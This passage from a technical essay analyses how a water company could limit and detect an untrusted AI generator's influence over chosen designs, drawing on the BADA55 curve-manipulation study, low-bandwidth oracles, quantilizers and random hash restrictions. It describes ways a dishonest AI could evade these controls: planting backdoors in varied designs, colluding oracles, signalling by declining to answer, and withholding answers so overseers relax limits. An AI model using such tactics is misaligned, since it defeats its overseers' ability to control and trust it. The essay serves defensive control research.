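Near-copies can also cause problems when a panel votes on the pool. Some voting rules guarantee that adding a clone, a candidate whom every voter ranks right next to an existing one, cannot change the outcome except by winning in the other's place. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves that three well-known rules with this guarantee lose it for approximate clones when there are four or more candidates, however close the resemblance. However, in data from Scottish elections, skating competitions and small deliberating groups, removing one of two similar candidates changed the result less often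 the closer they were to being exact clones.

Weighting by distance also requires a suitable measure of distance, which *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) leaves to the user. Two control programs can differ in almost every line and still contain the same backdoor. A generator can therefore avoid the penalty by writing 100 truly different designs and putting the backdoor into each. That takes more work than renaming variables, but probably not much more for an AI system that can already write 100 different designs.

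Giving similar designs less weight can make a backdoored design more likely to be chosen. Suppose that 90 of the 100 designs are close variants of a standard layout, because most engineers would build the station that way. Nine others are each unusual in a different way, and the last is a backdoored design unlike any of the rest, planted by the generator. In a uniform draw, the company has a 1 per cent chance of installing the backdoor. The new weights count the 90 variants as one group out of 11, which raises that chance to 9 per cent. The generator's selection power hardly changes, because the weights would favour a rare design from an honest generator just as much.

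## Private search before proposing, and the case of elliptic curves

A generator that writes 800 designs and deletes 700 of them is searching in private, and its influence depends on how many candidates it can try. Bernstein and Lange (2016), in *Failures in NIST’s ECC standards*, give a formula for this in cryptography, where a standards body proposes a single option for everyone to use. If a flaw occurs in a fraction ε of the candidates and the proposer can choose among N of them, it can propose a flawed one with probability

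1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≈ Nε.

The term (1 − ε)ᴺ is the chance that all N candidates are free of the flaw, assuming they are independent. The approximation works when Nε is well below 1. If one candidate in a million has the backdoor, a generator that privately tries 1,000 candidates has about a one in 1,000 chance of finding one that does. The chance rises to 63 per cent with a million tries and 99 per cent with 4.6 million.

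### A limit of log₂ N bits

Suppose a generator draws N candidates from the reference distribution Q and submits one of them. The submitted candidate can be in the target set T only if at least one of the N is. Each candidate is in T with probability Q(T), so the probability that at least one is in T is at most N × Q(T). Therefore P(T)/Q(T) is at most N, and the selection power is at most log₂ N bits. The candidates need not be independent, and the bound holds for every target set, so the max-divergence is also at most log₂ N bits. A thousand candidates give at most 10 bits, and raising the limit by one bit requires twice as many candidates.

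The same limit holds if the generator draws N whole pools honestly and submits one. Suppose the water company applied its selection rule to all N pools. Each choice would fall in T with the reference probability, and the real choice is one of them, so its chance of being in T is at most N times the reference probability.

With eight private pools the limit is 3 bits, but the actual gain is often smaller. If the company draws at random, the pool with the most port designs contains about 17 of them on average instead of 12.5, a gain of only half a bit. If the company takes the cheapest design, the generator can submit a pool whose cheapest design has a port. It will find such a pool 66 per cent of the time, a gain of 2.4 bits. For the one-in-a-million backdoor, the generator gains almost the full 3 bits under either rule.

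A generator that can pick individual designs from all eight pools is still limited to 3 bits under random choice. Under highest-score choice, the limit rises by up to 6.6 bits (log₂ 100), because a single backdoored design among the 800 may be enough.

### The BADA55 study

The most thorough study of private search comes from cryptography. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic done modulo a large prime, and two computers can use one to agree on a secret key over an insecure connection. An elliptic-curve standard fixes the prime and the coefficients so everyone can use the same curve instead of generating their own.

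Bernstein, Chou and colleagues asked in *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014) how easily a dishonest standards body could get a weak curve accepted. They wrote the paper as mock advice to the attacker and extended it in 2015. The standards body corresponds to the generator, the public's acceptance criteria to the checker, and the weak curves to the target set. The pool has only one entry.

Bernstein and colleagues assume that the standards body and an eavesdropper secretly know of a weakness in a fraction ε of the curves that pass all public tests. To gauge plausible values of ε, they calculated how often known attacks would work against curves that nobody had selected to resist them. These rates ranged from one curve in 16 to about one in 30 million. For their demonstrations, they replaced the secret weakness with a harmless but rare pattern, usually the digits BADA55 in a coefficient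 written in hexadecimal (base 16, with the letters A to F as extra digits).

The researchers then went through five sets of acceptance criteria. In the first, the public checks only that known attacks fail. These checks are already quite selective. Only 32 of a million sampled curves passed the strictest version, which also covers the "twist", a related curve that attackers can exploit when software skips a check on its inputs. But a standards body can start from a weak curve and look for a variant that passes. The researchers filled the coefficient b with repetitions of a pattern containing BADA55 and repeatedly increased it by one until the curve passed, which took 1,131 steps and 78 minutes on one processor core. The French agency ANSSI and its Chinese counterpart OSCCA have both published standard curves with no justification beyond passing such checks.

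All but the last three of the coefficient's 64 digits still matched the pattern, which would happen by chance about once in 2²⁴⁴ curves. The attacker therefore got 244 bits of influence from roughly a thousand tries. This exceeds the log₂ N limit of 10 bits because that limit applies to a generator that draws its candidates from Q, and this one constructed them.

### Hashing a public seed

The second set of criteria rules out working backwards from a chosen curve. A hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length number, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. The standards body publishes an input, called the seed, and anyone can confirm that hashing it produces the curve's coefficient. The US standards agency NIST published such curves, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had produced from unexplained seeds.

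This check confirms only that someone computed a hash correctly. A curve would pass even if its proposer had tried a billion seeds and published the one they liked. Michael Scott pointed this out in 1999, soon after NIST announced its curves, noting that if one curve in a million had a secret weakness, the NSA could generate a million seeds. NIST described the check correctly, as confirming that the coefficient came from the seed, but some standards overstated it. According to SafeCurves' *Rigidity*, a page on a website that Bernstein and Lange set up in 2013, the banking standard ANSI X9.62 called the check proof that the parameters "were indeed generated at random".

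Bernstein and colleagues carried out such a search for a curve that passed the strictest public tests and had a coefficient beginning with BADA55EC. One curve in 2³² has such a coefficient. For the 256-bit curve, the search took seven hours on 41 graphics cards, each computing 170 million hashes a second. That is about 2⁴⁷ seeds, as expected if one curve in 2¹⁵ passes the tests. Seeds that fail the tests don't count towards N, so the search covered about 2³² acceptable curves and gained 32 bits.

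The BADA55 Research Team, as the authors call themselves online, generated about 2⁵⁰ hashed curves (roughly a million billion) in two days on this cluster and published three of them, one for each of three NIST primes. They think a larger search, for a weakness that affects one curve in a trillion, is also feasible.

### Seeds from familiar constants

Brainpool, a German consortium, objected to NIST's unexplained seeds and in 2005 published curves whose seeds came from the digits of the constant e. Cryptographers call such constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Using one keeps a proposer from choosing the seed freely, but the proposer can still choose the procedure that turns the constant into a curve. For their third set of criteria, Bernstein and colleagues listed choices they thought the public would accept without complaint.

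| Free choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Constant (such as π, e, √2 or cos 1) or its reciprocal | almost 34 |
| Where to start reading digits, and whether to round | about 3 |
| Hash function | 10 |
| Size and position of a counter in the hash input | 9 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 |
| Order of the bytes | 2 |
| How the seeds of the two coefficients are related | 8 |

These options combine into nearly a million procedures, each producing one curve. This time the authors accepted the digits BADA55 anywhere in a 128-digit coefficient, which happens once in about 2¹⁷ curves, so they could expect around eight hits. They published two curves. The first uses cos 1 and comes with a plausible reason for every step, such as "maximum security" for the hash function, and the second uses e. With only one example, readers might have wondered whether the authors had found an odd string by chance and then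 claimed it as their target. A second example with the same string makes that much less likely.

The authors report that people who see one such procedure usually notice only a few of the free choices and cannot imagine that there could be a million alternatives. If the proposer could also vary the prime and the form of the equation, there would be more than a billion alternatives.

The BADA55 Research Team (2015) ran the procedure in the Brainpool standard and found that it produced only the largest of the standard's seven "verifiably pseudo-random" curves. The six others came from a slightly different procedure, which Brainpool described a few years later, after the cryptographer Hal Finney asked for one. Apparently nobody had tried to verify the curves in the meantime.

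In most of the Brainpool curves, the two coefficients also share a long run of digits. In the 256-bit curve the run is 24 hexadecimal digits long, and the probability of such a match by chance is about 2⁻⁹⁶ for any given pair of positions. The match occurred because the procedure gave the hash function the same input twice. An overseer who treated every extremely improbable feature as a sign of manipulation would have wrongly concluded that someone had manipulated the curves.

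### Rigid procedures

Bernstein and Lange's remedy is rigidity, meaning that the generation process limits how many curves a proposer could have produced. SafeCurves distinguishes four levels. The ANSSI curve is "trivially manipulatable" and the NIST curves are "manipulatable". Brainpool's are "somewhat rigid", because nobody explained details such as the choice of hash function. A "fully rigid" process is completely explained, for example as taking the smallest prime and the smallest coefficient that meet stated requirements. According to Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, an attacker needs no search at the first level, is limited by computing power at the second, and is limited by the number of arbitrary choices at the third.

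The fourth and fifth sets of criteria in the BADA55 study test how much full explanation helps. In the fourth, the public wants the smallest numbers that meet stated requirements. Black, Bos and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, had proposed curves of this type in *Elliptic Curve Cryptography (ECC) Nothing Up My Sleeve (NUMS) Curves* (2014). A proposer can still choose the requirements. Bernstein and colleagues counted 4 security levels, 8 sizes and 8 shapes of prime, 24 combinations of equation and related conditions, and several smaller choices, for a total of 294,912 options. They produced no example curve for this set because a coefficient that has to be small cannot also spell BADA55.

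In the fifth, the public accepts only the fastest curve. This leaves fewer than 80 primes and 12 combinations of security criteria, or fewer than 960 curves.

If one curve in a million has a weakness, Bernstein and Lange's formula gives the attacker a 65 per cent chance of finding such a curve with the million procedures based on familiar constants. The chance is 26 per cent with the smallest-number criteria and at most 0.1 per cent with the speed criterion. The corresponding limits on influence are 20, 18 and just under 10 bits. These figures treat every option as a separate random curve, although some options produce the same curve.

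Explaining every step therefore helps surprisingly little if the proposer can choose among many good explanations. Most of the improvement comes from a speed requirement that anyone can test. Bernstein has a stake in this comparison because he designed Curve25519, which holds most of the speed records, but others can check the number of competitive primes. He and his coauthors know of no proposal that leaves only one possible curve.

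*Curve manipulation, revisited*, a message to an internet standards group, argues that the threat is implausible because a weakness would have to be common enough to hit with a few choices, yet so well hidden that nobody had ever glimpsed it. This objection is strong for a process with 960 options, where the weakness would have to affect about one curve in a thousand, but weaker for hashed seeds, where one in a trillion may be enough. *How rigid is rigid enough?*, another message to the group, gives an example of an important property that varies a lot between curves: at one standard size, only about one in 50 otherwise suitable curves resists attacks through the twist.

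Rigidity also doesn't protect against bad luck. A contributor to *Safecurves v Brainpool / Rigid v Pseudorandom* noted that small coefficients may persuade others that nobody searched for a weak curve, but give no protection against a weakness that nobody knows about. Even a proposer who exerted no influence would choose a curve with such a weakness with probability ε.

The same discussion considered seeds that nobody controls, such as a hash of share prices on a future date. Johannes, a participant, replied that sceptics could still claim someone had chosen the rule afterwards, and that the choice of hash function would remain open. Bernstein and Lange warn that attackers might be able to afford to manipulate "verifiably random" data from Bitcoin.

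### From curves to pools of AI proposals

The 100 designs at the pumping station have also passed a known set of tests, and the company can estimate how much freedom those tests leave by listing the details a designer could settle either way without a reviewer objecting. Twenty independent yes-or-no choices allow about a million different designs, and up to 20 bits of influence if honest designers would choose each option equally often. Judging by the curve study, reviewers who see only finished designs will probably underestimate this freedom.

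Bernstein and colleagues give no evidence, and do not claim, that anyone has used this freedom to sabotage a real standard. They inferred what the public would accept from what it had accepted before. The secret weakness is also hypothetical. In *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (2024), Bernstein and Lange still described further classes of weak curves only as "conceivable". Weaknesses in software are much more common, so a generator of control programs may need far fewer tries to find one.

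The log₂ N limit is harder to transfer. If the company ran the generator on its own hardware and allowed only enough computing time for 16 pools, private search over whole pools could add at most 4 bits. But an AI system that can deliberately write a port into a design doesn't need to search for one, just as the authors didn't need to search for their first curve. For the limit to hold, something has to stop the generator from working backwards, as the hash function did for curves. A committed seed could do this by fixing in advance what an honest language model must output, provided the generator cannot try many seeds, prompts or settings first.

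## Selection procedures that cap the generator's influence

The log₂ N limit on private search doesn't apply to an AI system that can write a backdoor on demand, but the water company can still cap the AI's influence by changing the selection procedure. The company can let the AI pick only from a fixed list, draw from the best part of a trusted distribution, or accept only designs from a random subset. It can do any of these without knowing the AI's goal.

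### A fixed list of answers

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape its operators' control, and could send at least one message that would let it escape. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" can only pick an answer from a list that its operators have written in advance and believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

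A random pick from a list of N answers produces each answer with probability 1/N. The oracle can therefore make an answer, or any consequence of it, at most N times as likely as a random pick would. This caps the oracle's influence at log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 5 bits for a list of 32 answers.

The company could ask its own engineers for 32 designs and let the AI choose one. If the engineers put the backdoor into one design in a million, the chance that the company installs it is at most 32 in a million, however intelligent the AI is.

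This cap is relative to a random pick, and an honest oracle doesn't pick at random. Suppose the company asks which of two suppliers to use, and an honest oracle would recommend the second only one time in 1,000. A dishonest oracle can recommend the second every time, which is a gain of about 10 bits over the honest rate, even though the list has only two answers. The company therefore has to be able to accept every answer on the list.

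Some questions also give the oracle more influence than others. If the company asks which share price will rise most, investors may buy whichever share the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

The bits add up over any series of choices, including successive questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but need to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is safe on its own, but the two oracles can collude to send a dangerous 10-bit message.

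The paper proposes checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second, and building oracles that optimize only for the reward for their next answer. This removes the motive to collude, but the combined answer still carries 10 bits. If the motive remains, the 10-bit cap is the only limit left on the oracles' influence.

A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that an AI that may decline to answer can also convey one bit per question by choosing whether to answer, even if the overseer fully controls the content of its answers. The commenter wondered whether an AI could conquer the world with a kilobyte of such bits, which would take about 8,000 questions. The timing of an answer can convey information as well, but the overseer can prevent this by always delivering results after a set time.

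### Quantilizers

Choosing from a short list makes little use of a capable generator. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a procedure that works with a whole distribution of options. She was concerned with flawed goals rather than dishonest generators. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes her work, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, with a goal that doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

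Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution B, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks the options by score, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and draws at random from that fraction. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth. With q = 1, it imitates the base, and as q approaches zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring option.

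Keeping only a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/q, apart from an option on the boundary, which may get less. So the quantilizer's distribution P satisfies

P(x) ≤ B(x)/q for every option x.

Now let c(x) be a hidden cost that the score ignores. Nobody needs to know what it is, but it must never be negative. Then

Σ P(x) c(x) ≤ Σ (B(x)/q) c(x) = (1/q) Σ B(x) c(x).

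The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for the top tenth and 100 times for the top hundredth. If the cost is 1 for options in a target set T and 0 for all others, this bound becomes P(T) ≤ B(T)/q. Selection power relative to the base is at most log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for the top tenth.

Taylor also proved that no other procedure with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the proof. If a procedure makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, the entire hidden cost might lie in that option, and the guarantee fails. A safe procedure must therefore give each option x a probability of at most B(x)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within that limit by giving the highest-scoring options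 as much probability as allowed. A procedure that can choose something the base would never produce has no guarantee at all.

The guarantee on expected cost can fail if costs can be negative. Suppose half the designs from the base have a hidden cost of £10m and the other half a hidden saving of £10m, so the average cost is zero. If the costly designs happen to score best, drawing from the top half costs £10m every time, although the bound of twice the average cost is zero. Carey shows that when hidden savings can be arbitrarily large and hidden costs cannot, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than anything in between. When both can be arbitrarily large, only imitation has a guarantee. The cap on selection power holds in all these cases, because a probability is never negative.

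Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot was scored for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that score leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring fraction q of games played by people, did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only on the hopping task, with q at 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. Carey had only 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top 1 per cent was about four games, probably too few to learn from.

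### A finite pool and an untrusted base

The company can build a quantilizer by drawing a pool of n designs from the base, ranking them, and choosing one at random from the best k. The pool contains n × B(T) target designs on average, and each has at most a 1/k chance of being chosen, so P(T) is at most (n/k) × B(T). Choosing from the ten cheapest of 100 designs makes a target at most ten times as likely as it is under the base. The bound holds exactly, even for small pools.

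It applies relative to whatever distribution supplied the designs. If an untrusted generator supplies a base whose max-divergence from the reference distribution Q is b bits, then B(x) ≤ 2ᵇ Q(x), and

P(x) ≤ B(x)/q ≤ (2ᵇ/q) Q(x).

The limit on expected cost rises from 1/q to 2ᵇ/q times the reference level. A single planted backdoor in a pool of 100 designs already has 10,000 times its reference share. If the planted design is among the ten cheapest, drawing from those ten multiplies its chance of being chosen by another ten, and the company installs the backdoor one time in ten. A quantilizer limits only the increase that comes from ranking, so the company still needs a trustworthy base distribution.

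Repetition also weakens the guarantee. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the company draws separately from the top tenth for each of twenty software modules, the caps add up to 66 bits, which is too loose to rule out much. If it draws once from the top tenth of whole programs, the cap stays at 3.3 bits, but the company has to produce and compare them.

The procedure is also inefficient. Keeping one sample in 1,024 discards the other 1,023 in exchange for 10 bits of selection towards a better design. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, concludes that training larger models for longer would probably be a more efficient way to get better results. *Quantilization*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation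 Forethought wrote that how to train one is an open problem. Sampling and ranking a pool is easy by comparison, as long as the company can afford the samples.

### A random restriction

*How to safely use an optimizer*, by Simon Fischer, describes a method that needs no trusted generator. Fischer took the idea from the proof-of-work puzzles used by blockchains, in which a computer has to find an input whose hash meets some condition.

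The company randomly chooses a hash function that assigns every possible design a number from 0 to m − 1, and announces that it will accept only designs with the number 0. About one design in m has this number. The AI has to find a design that has the number 0 and passes the checker. The company can verify both conditions, and its checker can be any program it can run, even a slow one.

Let S be the set of designs that pass the checker, D the dangerous designs among them, and R the random subset that the company will accept. |S| and |D| are the numbers of designs in S and D. The method works if m is much larger than |D| but smaller than |S|. Then R will probably contain some designs but no dangerous ones. If R contains no dangerous designs, even an all-powerful AI cannot get one accepted.

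The hash function has to come from a "strongly universal" family, which means that each number is equally likely and any two different designs get independent numbers. It doesn't have to be cryptographically secure. The number of random bits it needs grows only in proportion to the length of a file, whereas a completely random subset would require a separate random decision for every possible file.

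Fischer proves two claims. The first is that R probably contains no dangerous design. Each dangerous design is in R with probability 1/m, and the probability that at least one of them is in R cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, so

Pr(R contains a dangerous design) ≤ |D|/m.

The second claim is that X, the number of acceptable designs in R, is close to |S|/m. Each acceptable design is in R with probability 1/m, so the average of X is |S|/m. Each one contributes (1/m)(1 − 1/m), which is less than 1/m, to the variance. Variances add when every pair of designs is independent, so the variance of X is less than |S|/m.

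Chebyshev's inequality states that a quantity differs from its average by d or more with a probability of at most its variance divided by d². For X to be zero, it has to differ from its average by |S|/m. Therefore

Pr(X = 0) < (|S|/m) / (|S|/m)² = m/|S|.

Suppose there are 2⁶⁰ acceptable designs, 2²⁰ of them dangerous, and the company accepts one design in 2⁴⁰. On average, 2²⁰ (about a million) acceptable designs survive. The probability that any dangerous design survives is at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. The probability that no acceptable design survives is also below one in a million.

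The proof of the first claim applies to any target set T, not just to dangerous designs. The chance that the AI can submit a design from T is at most |T|/m, while a uniform draw from all acceptable designs would pick one with probability |T|/|S|. The AI's selection power relative to that uniform draw is therefore at most log₂(|S|/m) bits, the logarithm of the average number of survivors. In the example, this bound is 20 bits. The table covers other acceptance rates.

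| Acceptance rate | Average number of acceptable survivors | Cap on selection power | Chance that a dangerous design survives (at most) | Chance that nothing acceptable survives (less than) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻³⁰ | 1.1 billion | 30 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1 million | 20 bits | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 1,024 |
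| 2⁻⁵⁸ | 4 | 2 bits | 1 in 275 billion | 1 in 4 |

When only about one acceptable design survives, the AI has almost no choice, and the result resembles a uniform draw from S. As Fischer notes, this is roughly a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, where the acceptable designs are the top fraction. A company that prefers a different base distribution can give some designs a higher chance of acceptance than others.

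The restriction also makes the AI's task harder. At a rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, an AI that can only try designs one by one needs to try about a trillion acceptable ones to find one that survives. Fischer suggests that a milder restriction might be enough for an AI of limited ability, because the AI would be unable to find the few dangerous designs that survived. This assumes that, as the restriction tightens, the difficulty of finding acceptable designs doesn't grow faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones. He has not explored that assumption in detail.

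### Setting the acceptance rate

The company in the example knew both counts, but in practice it would know neither. Fischer admits he has no concrete method for choosing m. He expects the task to be feasible because, if dangerous plans are as rare as he assumes, |D| is many orders of magnitude smaller than |S|, which leaves a wide range of safe values. To estimate the number of acceptable answers, he suggests looking at similar but easier problems with known solutions.

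Even a wide range is easy to miss, because the counts are of files, not ideas. Suppose each design can include a comment with 40 bits of arbitrary text, and the company forgets this. Every design then has 2⁴⁰ versions, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ acceptable files and 2⁶⁰ dangerous ones. The ratio between them hasn't changed, but at the old rate of 2⁻⁴⁰ about a million dangerous files survive, and the AI needs only one. The company would have to tighten the rate to 2⁻⁸⁰ or delete the comments before hashing. Deleting comments is easy, but many other details of a program can also vary without affecting what it does.

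If the company is willing to relax the rate, an AI can exploit this by withholding acceptable answers. Suppose the company starts at 2⁻⁵⁸ and doubles the rate after each failure. After 38 failures the rate is 2⁻²⁰, and on average one dangerous design survives at that rate.

A company that knew |S| could recognise such a refusal. At 2⁻⁵⁰, the chance that no acceptable design survives is less than 1 in 1,024, so an all-powerful AI that returns nothing is almost certainly withholding a design. A weaker AI might fail to find any of the 1,024 survivors, and the company could not tell that failure from a refusal.

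One commenter thought that gradually relaxing the rate would work for mathematical proofs. The company would see a long series of failures and then a proof, and the AI would have only a couple of bits of choice over that proof. Fischer replied that this would be dangerous if the AI withheld answers, and the commenter proposed to stop using any AI that did. But it is hard to know when an AI is withholding answers. Fischer's suggestion of comparing several AI systems helps, because a system that withholds an answer has to predict whether people or other systems will find it. If it guesses wrong, the company can scrap or retrain it.

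Fischer also mentions that one could estimate |D| by asking for dangerous answers at various rates and throwing them away. An AI that withholds ordinary answers could withhold these too, which would make dangerous designs look rarer than they are.

### What one bit can buy

Gwern's database example, in which one bit makes every plan use the less secure of two databases, challenges all three procedures. The reply that choosing between two random survivors gives the AI much less freedom holds for the random restriction. The other two procedures can allow what Gwern described with the same one-bit cap.

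If the company asks a low-bandwidth oracle which of the two databases to use, the oracle can pick the less secure one every time. A quantilizer that draws from the top half will also always use that database if the plans that contain it score higher than all the others. In that case the company's score determines the choice, so the AI would need some influence over the score. Under the random restriction with two survivors, the AI's chance of getting the less secure database rises from 50 to 75 per cent, which amounts to only 0.58 bits. The AI can come close to the full bit only for rare targets. For example, if a flaw occurs in one plan in a million, a second random survivor nearly doubles the AI's chance of getting a plan with that flaw.

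The reply to Gwern depends on few plans surviving the restriction. In the worked example, about a million survive, and the AI can choose any of them. If the database is one of 16 independent details, each with two options that are equally common in honest plans, then each combination of options appears in about 16 of the surviving plans. The AI can therefore almost certainly settle all 16 details as it likes, even though the restriction has probably removed all 2²⁰ dangerous designs the company had in mind.

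The method's safety therefore depends on dangerous answers being rare, which Fischer assumes only for modest requests. If someone asks the AI running a paperclip factory for 10³⁰ paperclips, most ways of meeting the request will be harmful.

Another commenter doubted that dangerous answers would be rare for the most ambitious tasks, such as using AI to change the world's strategic situation. Those tasks involve technology that could be used to take over the world. The commenter thought the method looked very useful for less ambitious tasks.

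Gwern's objection that computer systems are normally insecure applies even to modest requests. Fischer answered that an overseer could keep the AI's computer off the internet. Gwern replied that people had once expected to be that careful with language models too, but connected them anyway. Fischer agreed and said his proposal doesn't solve that problem.

The two seem to be right about different kinds of flaw. A backdoor that relies on both a compiler bug and a precise hardware timing fault should be very rare among working programs, as Fischer says, and a random restriction would almost certainly remove it. But a default password or a poorly chosen database is common enough to survive any restriction that leaves more than a handful of plans.

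### From bits to harm

Suppose harm would occur with probability h if the generator had no influence. If its influence is capped at b bits, harm occurs with probability at most 2ᵇ × h.

| Probability of harm without influence | Limit with 1 bit | Limit with 10 bits | Limit with 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
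| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | none | none |
| 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | none | none |

The same multiplication limits the expected damage, by the argument used for quantilizers. If the expected damage without influence is £1,000 per station, a 10-bit cap keeps it to about £1m. In both cases the company has to get the starting figure from somewhere else, and it has to be the figure for the baseline that the cap uses. For the low-bandwidth oracle, that baseline is a random pick from the list; for the quantilizer, it is the base distribution; and for the random restriction, it is a uniform draw from everything that passes the checker. Flaws may be much more or less common in a uniform draw from all passing programs than in the programs engineers actually write. Harm already in the baseline, like the forgotten database password, would remain even with a cap of zero bits.

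The limit applies equally to good results. If an honest generator would produce an excellent pumping design once in a billion tries, a procedure with a 10-bit cap delivers one at most once in a million. A company that wants designs far better than its reference generator usually produces has to allow more bits, which the AI can also use for a backdoor.

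## Testing pools against samples from a reference generator

A cap limits a generator's influence but doesn't show whether the generator has tried to use that influence. To find out, the water company can collect designs from the untrusted generator and from a reference generator, then use a two-sample test to look for differences between the two sets.

The company sends the same requests to both generators, because designs for a small station and a large one would differ even if the same honest generator wrote them. For each request, it gets one pool from each generator, and the same checker filters both. The null hypothesis is that both generators have the same distribution of pools for every request. The company then computes a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the generators differ, and flags the untrusted generator if it is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

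### Setting the false-alarm rate

The company doesn't know how much honest pools vary, so it doesn't know how large a difference is too large. A permutation test solves this problem by reusing the data. Suppose the company sends ten requests, and its statistic is the number of port designs in the untrusted generator's ten pools minus the number in the ten reference pools. If the null hypothesis is true, each request's two pools could equally well have come from the opposite generators, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to assign the pools.

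The company computes the statistic for each arrangement and flags the generator only if the real arrangement is among the 51 highest. If the generators are the same and write each pool independently, the company flags the generator at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever the designs look like. The p-value is the share of arrangements that score at least as high as the real one.

The company has to swap whole pools because the designs in a pool may depend on one another. An honest generator might put a port into all 100 designs in a pool or into none of them. A test that shuffled individual designs would count those 100 designs as independent pieces of evidence and raise too many false alarms.

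A flag shows only that the generators differ, possibly for an innocent reason such as newer training data. The absence of a flag means little unless the test is highly sensitive, which depends largely on the number of samples.

### How many options a test needs

Suppose there are N kinds of option, and the company wants to detect any difference of at least d in total variation distance. If it knows the reference distribution exactly, it needs √N/d² options from the untrusted generator, up to a constant factor.

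In 2008 Paninski reached this figure with a test for whether all kinds are equally likely. His statistic is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample, which falls when a generator produces some kinds more often than others. *Differentially Private Testing of Identity and Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2017) builds on this statistic and notes that the same sample size is enough to test against any other known distribution. According to *As Easy as ABC* (2021), Paninski's test works only when the sample is small compared with the number of kinds, but several later tests need only the best possible order of sample size for every d.

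If the company can only sample the reference distribution, it needs more options in some cases. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number needed from each generator is the larger of

N^(2/3)/d^(4/3) and √N/d²,

again up to a constant. They measure distance on a scale twice as large as total variation distance, which changes only the constant.

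For a million kinds and a difference of one percentage point, the first expression gives 4.6 million and the second gives 10 million, so the company would need about 10 million options, or 100,000 pools of 100. Knowing the reference distribution would not reduce the order of this number. Paninski's count would not help either, because each kind would appear about ten times on average and only about 450 of the million would appear exactly once.

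For differences above about three percentage points, the first expression is larger, so having to sample the reference distribution increases the number of options the test needs. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) explains why. In the hardest cases, the two distributions share their common kinds and differ only in rare ones. The common kinds produce many repeats in the samples, which hide the few repeats that would distinguish the distributions. With far fewer than N^(2/3) options, no test can reliably separate some pairs of distributions, even when they differ by 50 percentage points.

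### A known target and an unknown one

The company needs far fewer options if it already suspects a particular target. Suppose the untrusted generator plants the one-in-a-million backdoor in 1 per cent of its designs. The chance that 300 designs include at least one backdoor is then 95 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). For an honest generator the chance is 0.03 per cent, so even one backdoor is strong evidence that the generator is planting them.

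This assumes that the generator inserts backdoors into designs independently. If it instead fills every hundredth pool with backdoors, inspecting three pools would find a backdoor only 3 per cent of the time, and the company would have to inspect one design from each of 300 pools.

The figure of ten million also comes from the worst case, in which the difference is spread across all million kinds, with half becoming 2 per cent more common and half becoming 2 per cent less common. This bias is the hardest to detect, but it is nearly harmless under random choice because no target gains more than 0.03 bits from it.

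A generator that concentrates its bias is easier to detect, even if the company doesn't know the target. *Sparse Uniformity Testing* (2021) treats detecting changes confined to a few kinds as a separate testing problem. A simple test counts pairs of options of the same kind. If all million kinds are equally likely, 300 honest options contain such a pair about 4 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent of the generator's output is of one kind, that kind appears at least twice in 300 options about 80 per cent of the time.

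The table extends this calculation to a generator that divides an extra percentage point of its output equally among several favourite kinds. The figures are for a known reference distribution in which all kinds are equally likely, with a false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent and a sensitivity of about 80 per cent.

| Number of favourite kinds | Increase in their probability | Selection power under random choice | Options needed |
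|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | 13.3 bits | 300 |
| 100 | 101 times | 6.7 bits | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 times | 1 bit | 350,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.02 times | 0.03 bits | 9 million |

These numbers are encouraging, but they depend on the company being able to tell when two designs are of the same kind. If the generator writes a different program around each backdoor, comparing whole files finds no repeats. There are also far more than a million possible programs. Tests for real text therefore need a way to measure partial resemblance.

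### Maximum mean discrepancy

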